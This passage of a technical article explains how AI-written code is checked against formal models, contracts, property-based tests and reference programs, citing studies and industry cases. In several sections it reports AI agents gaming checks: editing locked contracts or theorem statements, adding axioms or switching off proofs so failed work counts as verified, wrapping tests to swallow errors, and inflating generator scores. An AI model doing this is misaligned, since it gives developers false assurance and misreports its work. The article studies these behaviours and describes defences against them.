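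He then limited the model to three participants, who each made one change to a list of three elements. This gave 30,184 states and 4,913 complete behaviours, and he generated a test from each behaviour. These tests covered every branch of the C++ code. The handwritten tests had covered 21% of the branches, and millions of runs with a fuzzer, which generates random inputs, had covered 92%.

Hirschhorn copied his model from the code and could control every input, while the server's model was written long after the code and left out much of its detail. These differences between the two experiments probably matter more than the choice of method. Trace validation can succeed on a large existing system. Davis cites the Confidential Consortium Framework, whose developers spent months making the code and model of a secure consensus protocol agree, and found some bugs in the process.

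Agents may now do much of this work. MongoDB expects that once a team has built a conformance test harness, AI systems could write the models of the system's behaviour to use with it. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) already uses agents to write TLA+ models of existing code and automates the conformance checks. An agent adds logging to the code, collects traces, and repairs the model or the logging until the traces match the model.

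Trace validation alone would be easy to cheat, since a model that permits every step accepts every trace. Specula therefore combines it with model checking, where a model that is too permissive will reach states that break the invariants. Specula then tries to reproduce each violation in the real code. If it can't, the fault may be in the model or the invariant.

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and found 249 bugs. They reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Every bug was reproducible in the code, so they count no false positives. A reproducible violation is good evidence that the code breaks the stated invariant, but the developers still have to decide whether they want that invariant.

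### Deriving code and proving refinement

Translating a model directly into code avoids part of the problem. Davis mentions a compiler by the researcher Finn Hackett that turns TLA+ into Go. Hackett was also building a trace checker to test whether the resulting programs conform to their models, so even automatic translation doesn't remove the need for evidence.

For a web application, a developer can write the state machine in Dafny as a small *kernel*, with the rest of the application around it. The kernel has one function that takes the current state and a requested step, and returns either the next state or a refusal. Dafny proves that this function preserves r + p ≤ c, and then compiles it to JavaScript. The AI can rewrite the pages and buttons without affecting the proof.

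This protects the rule only if every change goes through the kernel and the kernel always receives the current state. If two servers both run the verified function on r = 0 and p = 0, it correctly approves 60 for each, and the customer gets 120. The code that loads and saves the state therefore has to make the whole operation atomic, and the kernel's proof doesn't cover that code.

A refinement proof can cover it. The proof needs a function f that translates each state s of the code into a state of the model. The starting states have to match, and for every step of the code from s to s′,

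either f(s) = f(s′), or the model permits a step from f(s) to f(s′).

Reading the database changes nothing in the model, so it falls under the first case. A database update that checks the limit and adds 60 to p corresponds to Request(60).

Whether the proof catches the double refund depends on the choice of f. If f takes p from the database, the second server's write replaces 60 with 60, which counts as no change, so the proof of that step succeeds. If p is the total of unsettled payment orders sent to the bank, the same request raises p from 60 to 120. The model forbids this change, so the proof correctly fails at that step.

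Few projects attempt formal refinement proofs. In *Trace Validation for TLA+*, Merz calls such proofs tedious, if possible at all, because models and distributed programs differ so much in detail and atomicity. He presents trace validation as the lightweight alternative.

### Replacing a consensus protocol with an AI's help

The clearest account of an AI building code against a checked model comes from Quint's developers. In *Reliable Software in the LLM Era*, Moreira describes how they changed Malachite, a production-grade *consensus engine*, which makes the computers in a network agree on the same sequence of decisions even if some are faulty or send false information. The team replaced its protocol, Tendermint, with Fast Tendermint, which can save one round of messages but needs more computers. To tolerate F faulty computers, a network needs 5F + 1 in total instead of 3F + 1, so tolerating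 one takes six computers instead of four.

A human protocol designer wrote Fast Tendermint in English, and the team already had a Quint model of the old protocol. The work then had four stages:

1. An AI changed the old model to follow the new description, and Quint's tools checked its syntax and types.
2. People explored the new model with the AI's help. They looked for paths to situations that ought to occur, then checked the required properties.
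3. The AI changed the production code. It received the old model, the new model and the differences between them, and asked people about design decisions that the model didn't cover, such as storage.
4. The AI wrote code to replay scenarios from the model in the real program and compare the results.

During the second stage, the team deliberately modeled a system with too many faulty computers. Disagreement should be possible in that case, so a model that still excluded it would have contained an unrealistic assumption. The team also found two small bugs in the English description in one afternoon, before any of the code existed.

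The model and its validation took about two days, and the code and tests about another week. Moreira says such a change would traditionally take a couple of months. That estimate comes from a company promoting its own tool, and it excludes the work that went into the original model. She estimates that writing a first model by hand takes a few days for a complex protocol.

The model also helped with debugging. Several times, the AI read the test logs and concluded that the program should have sent a particular message. It then checked the model, saw that the protocol didn't send that message at that point, and moved on to another explanation. With an English description, someone might have wondered whether the author had forgotten to mention the message.

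The evidence that Malachite's code conforms to the model is weaker than the evidence for the model. The replayed scenarios cover only selected paths. The AI also wrote the code that connects them to the program, so a mistake there could hide a difference between the program and the model. The team was still working on trace validation when Moreira wrote her account. Quint's developers have since released Quint Connect, a library for this kind of testing in Rust.

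JUXT, a software consultancy, reports a project that relied more on running the code. Claude built a distributed system from 3,000 lines of Allium, JUXT's own specification language, which is somewhere between TLA+ and structured prose. After a few days and 64 commits, the system handled thousands of requests per second. Crash tests kept exposing subtle bugs, which the team fixed by changing the specification. The specification was precise enough for an AI to build a working system quickly, but many of the event-ordering bugs appeared only when the system ran. Datadog's general process for agent-written code also includes evidence from running systems, with automatic checks first and then data from live systems that must confirm the result.

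### Fee solvency at Category Labs

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports a case in which the proof of a model was correct but the code still failed. Monad orders transactions before executing them. When it accepts a transaction, it can check only the sender's balance from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. If the sender can't pay the fee when the transaction executes, execution stops and the whole chain can halt.

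Monad reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. It accepts a sender's transactions only if their fees total less than the reserve, and during execution it cancels most transactions that would spend the reserve on anything else. The company wanted to prove *fee solvency*, meaning that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. People wrote the proof about the model by hand in July 2025 because AI agents were still poor at such proofs. It took four person-weeks.

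The work uncovered a design mistake before anyone had written the code. The design checked the reserve only in the sender's account. But a transaction from Bob can trigger a program that has permission to spend Alice's money, and that program could empty her account. If Alice's own transaction came next, she could no longer pay its fee. Each transaction passed its own check, and the failure appeared only when they ran in that order. The company revised the design to check every account whose balance had changed, except smart contract accounts.

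In January 2026, Codex with GPT-5.2 extended the model almost automatically to let users choose the size of their reserve. It designed its own version of the feature and proved fee solvency for it. The company also asked it for a counterexample to the company's own design, and it found one at the first attempt. Under that design, the system would accept transactions that couldn't pay for a period after a user raised the reserve.

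The code had a different bug. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances, and repeats a transaction if a balance it relied on turns out to be wrong. The reserve check read a provisional balance without recording that it relied on the exact amount. If an earlier transaction then changed the balance, the system didn't repeat the check. The model had no provisional balances, so its proof couldn't reveal this bug. One computer on the test network crashed, and the company fixed the bug long before the public launch.

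In June 2026, Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty C++ code and the written design, and the AI missed the bug in repeated trials. When given a formal contract for the function, it first produced a false proof sketch, but it found the bug once the company told it to search for a counterexample. Category Labs concluded from several such cases that agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample quickly when told to look for one. So it asks for counterexamples first, and for a proof only when the AI can't find any.

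The company later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, and says this proof would have caught the bug if it had come earlier. It has not yet verified the other half of the mechanism, the Rust code that determines which transactions to accept.

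## Contracts checked by running the code

The bug that crashed a computer on Monad's test network was in code that the proved model left out, and running the real program exposed it. Running the program is also the simplest way to check a contract. It needs no proof or model, and it works in any programming language.

### Assertions

A *run-time assertion* is a condition that the program tests when it reaches a certain line. In *Introduction to Contract Programming*, Wayne prefers to define it as "a conditional which, if false, indicates a bug in your program". In the ledger, the preconditions go at the top of transfer, before it changes anything. The postconditions go just before it returns, and they need a copy of the old balances for comparison. The invariant applies to the whole ledger, so the program has to test it before and after every operation, which D, a language with built-in contracts,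 does automatically.

When an assertion fails, the program normally stops. In Wayne's example, a program plays a number-guessing game. An assertion at the top of the function that handles a guess stops the game if the player repeats a guess. An assertion at the bottom requires the guess to be on the list of past guesses. It fails whenever the player guesses correctly, because the function records only wrong guesses. As in Eiffel, the kind of condition that fails indicates whether to look for the bug in the calling code or in the function. The bug is also easier to find because the program stops at the failed assertion instead of twenty calls later.

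So an assertion can stop a program before it returns a wrong answer, but the customer still can't make the transfer, and the next customer will run into the same bug. A postcondition is also checked late. By the time `transfer` compares the balances, it has already changed them, and something has to undo the change. A database can do this if the whole transfer is a single transaction. If the program has already sent a payment instruction to another bank, it can't take the instruction back.

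How long a check takes depends on the condition. Comparing the amount with the sender's balance takes almost no time. Checking that no other balance has changed means copying every balance before the transfer and comparing them all afterwards. With a million accounts, that adds about two million reads to each transfer. A sensible compromise is to keep the fast checks in the released program and run the slow ones only in tests, where the ledger can have ten accounts.

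The first section left open whether a transfer without enough money is the caller's mistake or a normal outcome. Groovy, a language for the Java platform, is adding a way to specify this in version 6. King explains in *Groovy 6 features for formal method advocates* (2026) that a failed `@Requires` condition is a bug in the caller, while `@ThrowsIf` declares an error that callers may rely on and handle.

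Python code can catch a failed assertion and carry on, and an agent under pressure to pass a test run could write code that does this. It is safer to put the assertions in a protected file that calls the agent's code from outside.

### A small demonstration with a cash machine

*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes adding contracts to vibe coding. A language model splits a request into tasks and writes a contract for each, a developer checks the contracts, and the model then writes and tests the code against them. Wang demonstrates this on one project, using the prompt "Build an ATM Java project for me".

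Without contracts, GPT-5.2 Instant wrote a constructor for bank accounts that accepted any values, including a negative balance or an empty account number. With four preconditions and four postconditions, which it also wrote, the model produced a constructor that rejected such values.

This is very little evidence, since Wang shows only one constructor from one project and reports no measurements. The second version also benefited from an explicit list of conditions, and a request to validate all inputs might have worked just as well.

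Wang checked the contracts by hand and judged them all correct, but one precondition mistakenly requires `this.balance >= 0`, which refers to the new account's balance. In Java, that balance is zero until the constructor sets it, so the condition is always true. The mistake did no harm here because the model's code tested the right value. The contract also allows the program to store money as floating-point numbers, in which 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3.

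### Property-based testing

An assertion is checked only when the code runs, and *property-based testing* runs the code many times. The developer writes a *property*, a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a *generator*, which produces the inputs. A library then runs the code on each generated input and checks the property. Hypothesis, the main library for Python, tries 100 inputs by default.

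A contract provides much of a property-based test. The preconditions define the valid inputs, and the postconditions are the property. But a weak property, like any other weak contract, is easy to satisfy. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses some elements would pass. The test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

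The ledger test checks that a transfer leaves the total unchanged. The version of transfer that reads both balances before writing either can fail this test if the contract doesn't exclude transfers from an account to itself. In one run, the generator creates eight accounts and has the fifth, with a balance of 7,312, send 4,806 to itself. The total rises by 4,806, so the test fails.

The library now *shrinks* the failing input by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. It might remove the other seven accounts, then reduce the amount and the balance to 1. It can't reduce the amount to 0, because the precondition requires a positive amount. In the simplified case, an account with one coin sends the coin to itself and ends up with two. A person or an AI can understand this case much more easily than the original.

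An SMT solver could find the same counterexample from the formula, but the test finds it only if the generator happens to produce the same account twice.

### What the generator leaves out

Suppose the generator picks the sender and the receiver independently from n accounts, each with equal probability. They are the same account with probability 1/n, so the chance of at least one self-transfer in k runs is

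1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

| Accounts | Chance of a self-transfer in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.997% | 44 |
| 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4,603 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | About 4.6 million |

The test almost surely tries a self-transfer with ten accounts but probably doesn't with a thousand, and without one it passes even though the code can create money. Real libraries don't choose accounts quite so evenly, but a larger and more realistic ledger can still make the test worse. The developer can use fewer accounts or make the generator choose the same account twice in a tenth of the runs. The second option gives at least a 99.997% chance of trying a self-transfer in 100 runs, however many accounts there are.

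The amount needs similar care. If the sender has 100 and the generator picks an amount between 1 and a million, only one draw in 10,000 meets the precondition, so 100 draws have a 99% chance of including no valid transfer. Generating the balance first and then an amount no larger than it works better.

If the contract excludes self-transfers, the generator should leave them out too, because a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm.

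Code coverage, the share of code that tests execute, is a poor guide to whether a generator is good enough. The faulty transfer function has four lines and no branches, so one ordinary transfer from Alice to Bob covers all of it. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, instead plants known faults in a program and counts how many the tests find.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) uses planted faults to compare property-based tests with example tests on four program modules. Per test, the property-based tests caught 6 to 33 times as many faults, but they caught very few that the example tests missed. A developer who already has thorough example tests may therefore gain less from adding properties than one would expect from the per-test figures.

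Random inputs also don't help much with faults that depend on timing, such as the double refund. King describes a counter with a similar race. When run under a tool designed to provoke such faults, the counter exceeded its limit of 1 about five times in seven billion runs.

### Comparing code with a reference program

Sometimes it is easier to write a second program than to state what the result should be. In *differential testing*, a script runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The second program, the reference, can be slow and simple as long as people trust it. For the ledger, it could store every transfer in a list and recalculate each balance from the beginning.

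Amazon Web Services (AWS) used this method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, such as a rule that forbids interns from creating task lists. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the team wrote a reference version of about 1,700 lines in Lean and a production version of about 15,700 lines in Rust, with optimisations and better error messages. They proved properties of the Lean version, including that Cedar denies a request whenever a "forbid" rule applies to it. They then tested whether the two versions agreed on random rules, data and requests. Each test ran for six hours a day, and most covered millions of inputs in that time.

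The team considered proving the Rust code correct directly but judged in 2024 that the tools for this were not ready. People wrote both versions of Cedar, but the same test would work on a production version written by an AI.

Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, and running the code revealed another 21. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Rust and Lean versions. Property-based tests of the Rust code alone found the other 11, eight of which violated the rule that printing a policy and reading it back must give the same policy.

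A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. In one case, the Lean version rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently because nobody had settled whether "length" meant the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team eventually dropped the feature.

If the generator had produced rules, data and requests separately, they would mostly have referred to things that didn't exist, so the team generated a description of the data first and made everything else fit it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". An additional generator reduced this to 9.7%.

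Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three appeared only with inputs that the generator almost never produced, three involved malformed input that it wasn't designed to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the first three was an endless loop in the part of Cedar that checks rules for type errors. The team found it because Lean required a proof of termination.

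In 2026, Keles found two more bugs in Cedar by testing it with a new library described in *Ephyra* (2026). One occurs when a batch of updates lists the same item twice. This case is much like a transfer from an account to itself and is easy to miss for the same reason.

The reference can also be an older program. Keles had AI agents compare Rust rewrites of the basic Unix commands, the bash shell and the version-control program git with the originals. In about eight hours, with a budget of up to $100 for each program, the agents found 30 bugs in the rewrite of the Unix commands, 17 in that of bash and 14 in that of git. This is a promising way to check software that an AI has rewritten, because the original's behavior defines thousands of small details that no contract covers, but it also treats the original's mistakes as correct.

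Keles let agents improve the generators, using scores for qualities such as input variety. But an agent could raise the scores without making the tests better at finding bugs.

### Letting an agent choose the properties

Most existing code has no contract. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer one. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a long prompt to read a module's code, documentation and callers, and to propose only properties that these support. The agent then writes and runs tests for those properties and reports the failures it judges to be real bugs.

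Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers had the model score the reports, then reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of the sample valid, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score on a later scale, 18 were valid. The tests cost about $10 per valid bug, not counting the reviewers' time.

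These judgements are uncertain. With a sample of 50, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be between 42% and 70%. The two reviewers also agreed only modestly before discussing their differences.

The researchers sent five of the bugs to the packages' developers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* reports that the agent's fix for this bug was wrong, so people had to write another. The paper also describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the test, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

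The developers of another package rejected a report about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested whether the date was always a Sunday, and for the older Julian calendar it wasn't. The developers said this was intentional, because the function's result and the day of the week belonged to different calendars. An agent can't reliably tell a bug from an odd but deliberate decision. A person who writes a contract in advance has already decided what the code should do, at least for the cases the contract covers.

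Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They ran its finished tests and checked 30 failures that nobody had yet sorted, of which only nine were real bugs. The 56% came from reports the agent had already judged to be bugs, so the two rates aren't comparable.

After sorting the failures and checking each candidate by hand, they reported 180 bugs. By the time of the paper, the developers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet responded to the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and the rest duplicated other people's reports.

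Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or similar errors. In the other 156 cases, the program gave a wrong result, so the agent needed a property to detect the bug. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned "null" instead of an empty text when given an empty text. In a sample of the agent's tests, 78% of the properties came from documentation, so the method depends heavily on someone having written down what the program should do.

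Deriving the expected results from the code's behaviour is much less useful for finding existing bugs, because the tests record that behaviour, bugs included, and can only detect later changes. In *PROGRESS* (2026), a conventional regression test generator caught none of 562 bugs planted in Java code.

### Turning a failed proof into a test

Proof and testing can also use the same contract. Groovy's contracts are ordinary conditions that the program can check as it runs. The experimental project groovy-verify, which is separate from Groovy, also tries to prove them with an SMT solver. If the solver can't handle a condition, that condition is still checked at run time.

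When the solver finds a counterexample, groovy-verify can write it out as a test. King gives the example of a function g(a, i) that returns item i of the list a without checking that the item exists. The solver finds that an empty list and i = −1 break it, and the tool writes a test that makes this call and expects an error. The test passes as long as the bug is there, so a pass confirms that the running program fails on this input. After repairing the code, the developer reverses the expectation and keeps the test to catch the bug if it returns.

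Running the code on the solver's counterexample could help show whether a proof failed because the code is wrong or because annotations are missing. If the code breaks its contract on that input, the code and contract conflict. If it doesn't, the proof may only lack a loop invariant or a lemma. This check isn't possible when the solver gives up without a counterexample.

The tool can also suggest a missing precondition, in this case that i must be a valid position in the list. A person should decide whether to accept such a suggestion, for the same reason that *ATLAS* doesn't let its model add preconditions.

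groovy-verify's developers use tests to check their verifier as well. They run functions whose contracts the solver has proved on a range of inputs, with the contracts switched on as run-time checks. A failure would mean that the proof did not match the program's behaviour.

### What contracts leave to tests and people

Most contracts describe what a function returns and what it changes. Users also care about other things, and a contract could in principle cover some of them.

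**Speed.** A contract can limit the number of steps a program takes. For example, it could require transfer to read at most two balances, and the programmer could add a counter to the code and prove that it never exceeds 2. A limit on steps would have ruled out the program in *Vero* that tried every assignment of workers to jobs. But the counter and its proof are extra work, and what users notice is the running time, which also depends on the computer, the network and whatever else is running. A typical requirement, such as that 99% of transfers finish within 200 milliseconds, covers many runs, so people usually check it by measuring. Tests can also reveal unexpected slowness. One of the bugs Keles reported is that PostgreSQL, a major database, takes exponentially longer to analyse a query as certain conditions are nested more deeply.

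**Resource use.** Contracts can also limit memory, disk space and open connections. These limits are difficult to prove because they depend on libraries, the operating system and everything the program has done so far. If every transfer adds a line to a log that nobody deletes, each call can meet its contract until the disk is full. Developers therefore tend to run the program for days under a heavy load and monitor the resources it uses.

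**Usability.** Some parts of usability are easy to formalise, such as the contrast between text and background or the number of steps needed to make a transfer. But developers have to watch people use the program to find out whether customers notice that they have chosen the wrong Bob. In the rejected Easter report, for example, the function worked as its developers intended, but they agreed that its meaning was confusing.

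**Outside services.** A contract can state what the program expects from a bank's payment service, for example that the bank answers each request exactly once. A verifier can then prove that the program works if the bank does this, but it can't prove that the bank will. The bank may change its code without notice, and its documentation may include little about delays or repeated answers. Tests often replace the bank with a simple imitation, but the imitation contains the same assumptions as the contract, so only tests against the real service can show that those assumptions are wrong. Similarly, groovy-verify assumes contracts for common functions in Java's standard library without proof, then checks them by running the real functions on sample inputs.

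**Behaviour nobody thought to state.** Suppose Alice taps "send" twice because the screen is slow, and the ledger moves 30 coins twice. Both transfers meet the contract. The contract could easily require each request to have its own number and the ledger to carry out each number at most once, but someone has to think of that rule first. Comparing the code with an older program may expose a difference that nobody had thought to ask about. People who didn't write the contract can also find missing rules by trying the program or by writing tests that are hidden from the AI, even when the code has already passed a verifier.

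## Code that passes verification and still misses the requirement

Suppose the ledger's contract requires only that no balance is negative and that a transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged. Both conditions are sensible, but if no balance is negative before the call, a transfer function that does nothing meets them, because it leaves every balance unchanged. A verifier therefore correctly accepts the function for every permitted input, even though it never moves money from Alice's account to Bob's.

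An AI can learn to look for programs that pass verification but miss the requirement, as Tan's model did in training. A better agent might write a transfer that works even though the contract doesn't require it to, but the proof would not be a reason to trust that it works.

A program that passes a verifier can miss its requirement in three ways. The AI may have switched off part of the proof or altered the contract, the contract may have no condition on the result, or its condition may be too weak. Scripts can detect most tampering, but someone has to test the contract itself to find a missing or weak condition.

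### Switched-off proofs and altered contracts

Every practical verifier has ways to accept a statement without proof. People need them for unfinished work and for library functions whose code they can't check. An agent can misuse the same features to appear to finish a task it can't do, as Philipp's agent did with the encryption scheme.

| What the AI does | Effect | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fact | The verifier relies on the fact without proving it | A script or verifier setting that bans the construct |
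| Leaves a proof unfinished | The file may still compile, with a warning | A rule that any gap counts as a failure |
| Exempts a function from checking | The verifier trusts the function's contract without examining its code | A ban on exemptions |
| Adds an axiom | Later proofs can use a statement that nobody has proved | A report of the axioms behind each finished proof |
| Edits the contract | The proof is valid but covers different conditions | Locked contract files and a comparison with the original |

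Models often change the contract or the code when they are asked only to add a proof. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a prose description, a contract, working code and a Verus proof. In one of its tasks, the model receives the contract and the code and may only add the proof. GPT-5.5 failed 86% of these tasks at the first attempt, and in 36% of those failures it had changed the contract or the code. Claude Opus 4.7 had done so in 29% of its failures. These figures count any change, so some of the edits may have been harmless.

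*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports similar behavior in Lean by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The model often added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a contract it wasn't allowed to change. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes. The researchers then added a check that restores the original text, explains the violation to the agent and lets it continue.

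A ban on particular constructs covers only those on its list. An axiom report needs no such list, because Lean can name every axiom a theorem relies on, including those used only through helper lemmas. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, accept a proof only if this report contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Unfinished lemmas and trust in compiled code both appear in the report as extra axioms. The researchers also require the theorem's statement to match the original byte for byte, and a script rechecks every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

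*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dafny agent with similar defences. One script confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file, and another searches for banned constructs. These scripts can miss a change in meaning. If a postcondition consists of a single named condition, such as TransferCorrect, the agent can leave the postcondition unchanged and redefine TransferCorrect as "true". *AxDafny* therefore uses a second language model to look for such changes. Locking the definitions along with the contract seems safer where the file layout allows it, since a language model can overlook a change that an exact comparison would catch.

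These defences protect the contract's text, whether the contract is good or bad. The quality of the contract matters more now that proofs are much easier to get. GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of the *VeriContest* problems at the first attempt. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from a 1,007-problem version of the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the newer model worked in Lean and could revise its proofs after each check. Still, current AI can apparently prove almost any true contract about a program of this size.

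### Contracts that ask for nothing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often code that passes verification still misses the requirement. They rebuilt a system that Li and others described in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of Python exercises, with ten attempts per problem.

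For each program that Dafny accepted, they asked two further questions. One was whether it had any postcondition at all. The other was whether a postcondition mentioned a *predicate* (a named yes/no condition) or a function from a separate specification file. They call this second test the *ensures-binding gate*, after Dafny's keyword for a postcondition. A program passes if

there is a postcondition E, and a predicate or function p defined in the specification, such that p appears in E.

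| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they terminate without run-time errors. It had proved nothing about whether they return the right answer.

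The model probably left out postconditions mainly because of the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word from the original system. The prompt's example has a function without a postcondition and a main program that lists the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these expectations during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model followed the example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the system. They didn't test other prompts or model families, so their figures don't show how often AI systems in general leave out postconditions.

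On HumanEval, 92.6% of the generated programs passed the standard tests, and 77.4% passed a stricter set. A developer's reason for using many of these programs would be that they passed the tests.

The 1.9% needs careful interpretation because the gate only checks for a name. It would reject a ledger function whose postcondition, B′(from) = B(from) − amount, is meaningful but written out in full, and it would accept a function whose postcondition is a predicate defined as "true". The 5.3% is more useful for most purposes because it doesn't depend on how the developer organises the files.

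Programs with a postcondition also passed their tests less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LiveCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so mainly on harder problems, so these gaps don't show that writing postconditions leads to worse code. On HumanEval, only 86 of the tested programs had one.

### Contracts that ask for too little

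Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which enforces the gate. Its agents split a problem into components, write a Dafny contract and an implementation for each, and repair them until they pass both Dafny and the gate. The gate was a response to an internal audit that found failures in roughly 27% of the components Dafny had accepted.

All 18,008 verified components that VCG produced in the study passed the gate. The researchers then ran VCG's Rust programs on hidden tests, counting a program as fully verified only if every component had passed. The problems came from MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 basic exercises, and the LeetCode part of *VeriContest*.

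| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A contract can mention the right predicate and still allow wrong results, because the predicate may be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a function meant to return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a predicate called MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is at least zero. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the gate. If someone put the two weak conditions on the ledger into a predicate called TransferCorrect, the do-nothing transfer would also pass both.

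A program can fail a test for reasons other than a weak contract. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the translation from Dafny to Rust or the code that connects the program to the tests might have introduced a fault. The tests themselves could be wrong, or the program might have run out of time or memory. The paper's totals don't separate these causes.

Results from *AxDafny* suggest that slow running time can cause many verified programs to fail tests. Breen and colleagues compiled 127 verified solutions to easy and medium programming problems into Python and ran the original tests. Of these, 38 passed, 83 exceeded the time limit, six ran out of memory, and none returned a wrong answer. As in *Vero*, the contracts set no limit on running time, so agents could choose slow methods. Dafny's translation into Python also made some programs slower. If many of VCG's failures were also due to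 time or memory limits, the 11.48% and 14.82% overstate how many weak contracts let through wrong answers.

Hidden tests can also understate the problem, because they don't reveal a weak contract if the code happens to be right. In an example from *VeriContest*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the contract, code and proof for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. The code is a correct binary search and passes every test, but the only postcondition is that the result has two entries. A function that always returns 0 and 0 would meet the same contract. The model also left out the precondition that the list is sorted, which binary search needs. The proof still succeeded because the contract didn't require the code to find the number.

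This seems to be common. Of VCG's fully verified *VeriContest* programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then ran the benchmark's full check on them, which also compares each contract with an expert-reviewed one, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. Some of the other contracts may differ harmlessly from the reference, for example by omitting a limit on input size. Even so, the result suggests that passing both a verifier and a good set of tests is weak evidence that the contract is right.

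### Running a contract on wrong answers

Xie and colleagues check postconditions with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a small program. The program takes an input and an output and reports whether the pair satisfies the postcondition. It should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. This tests the contract alone, without a proof.

The method is easy to try by hand on the ledger. Alice has 100, Bob 20 and Carol 50, and the call is transfer(Alice, Bob, 30). The table shows the weak contract, the same contract with the added condition that the sender's balance falls by the amount transferred, and the full contract.

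| What the code did | Alice, Bob, Carol afterwards | Weak contract | With the sender's balance | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct transfer | 70, 50, 50 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nothing | 100, 20, 50 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Moved 20 instead of 30 | 80, 40, 50 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Paid Carol instead of Bob | 70, 20, 80 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
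| Paid Bob without charging Alice | 100, 50, 50 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Moved the money from Bob to Alice | 130, −10, 50 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The weak contract accepts three of the five wrong results. It rejects the last one only because Bob can't pay 30. If the amount were 10, the balances would be 110, 10 and 50, and the weak contract would accept those too. The test therefore needs many different inputs.

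*VeriContest* also needs plausible wrong outputs, which it gets from three sources. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of each working program, for example with a missing edge case. A tool makes small mechanical changes to the code, such as replacing one operator with another. A script alters correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. A typical problem has about 2,600 wrong outputs.

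Post2Exe could convert 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions, and it found 60 that accepted a wrong output. One was for the same task of finding a number's first and last position. The reference contract used −1 for "not found" but did not rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues added the missing condition.

The remaining 152 postconditions contained something that Post2Exe couldn't run, such as a condition on infinitely many values. Human reviewers found that 13 of them were incomplete. The share that Post2Exe couldn't convert rose from 5.3% for easy LeetCode problems to 18% for hard ones, so the check is less often available for the contracts that most need it.

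In all, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 contracts, or 13.1% of the benchmark. One was for a problem about dividing tomato and cheese slices between two kinds of burger, where the answer is two numbers, or an empty list if no division works. The contract required a division to exist whenever the answer had two numbers, but it didn't require two numbers whenever a division existed. A program could therefore satisfy the contract by always returning an empty list, which is much like the do-nothing transfer. The correction made the condition apply in both directions.

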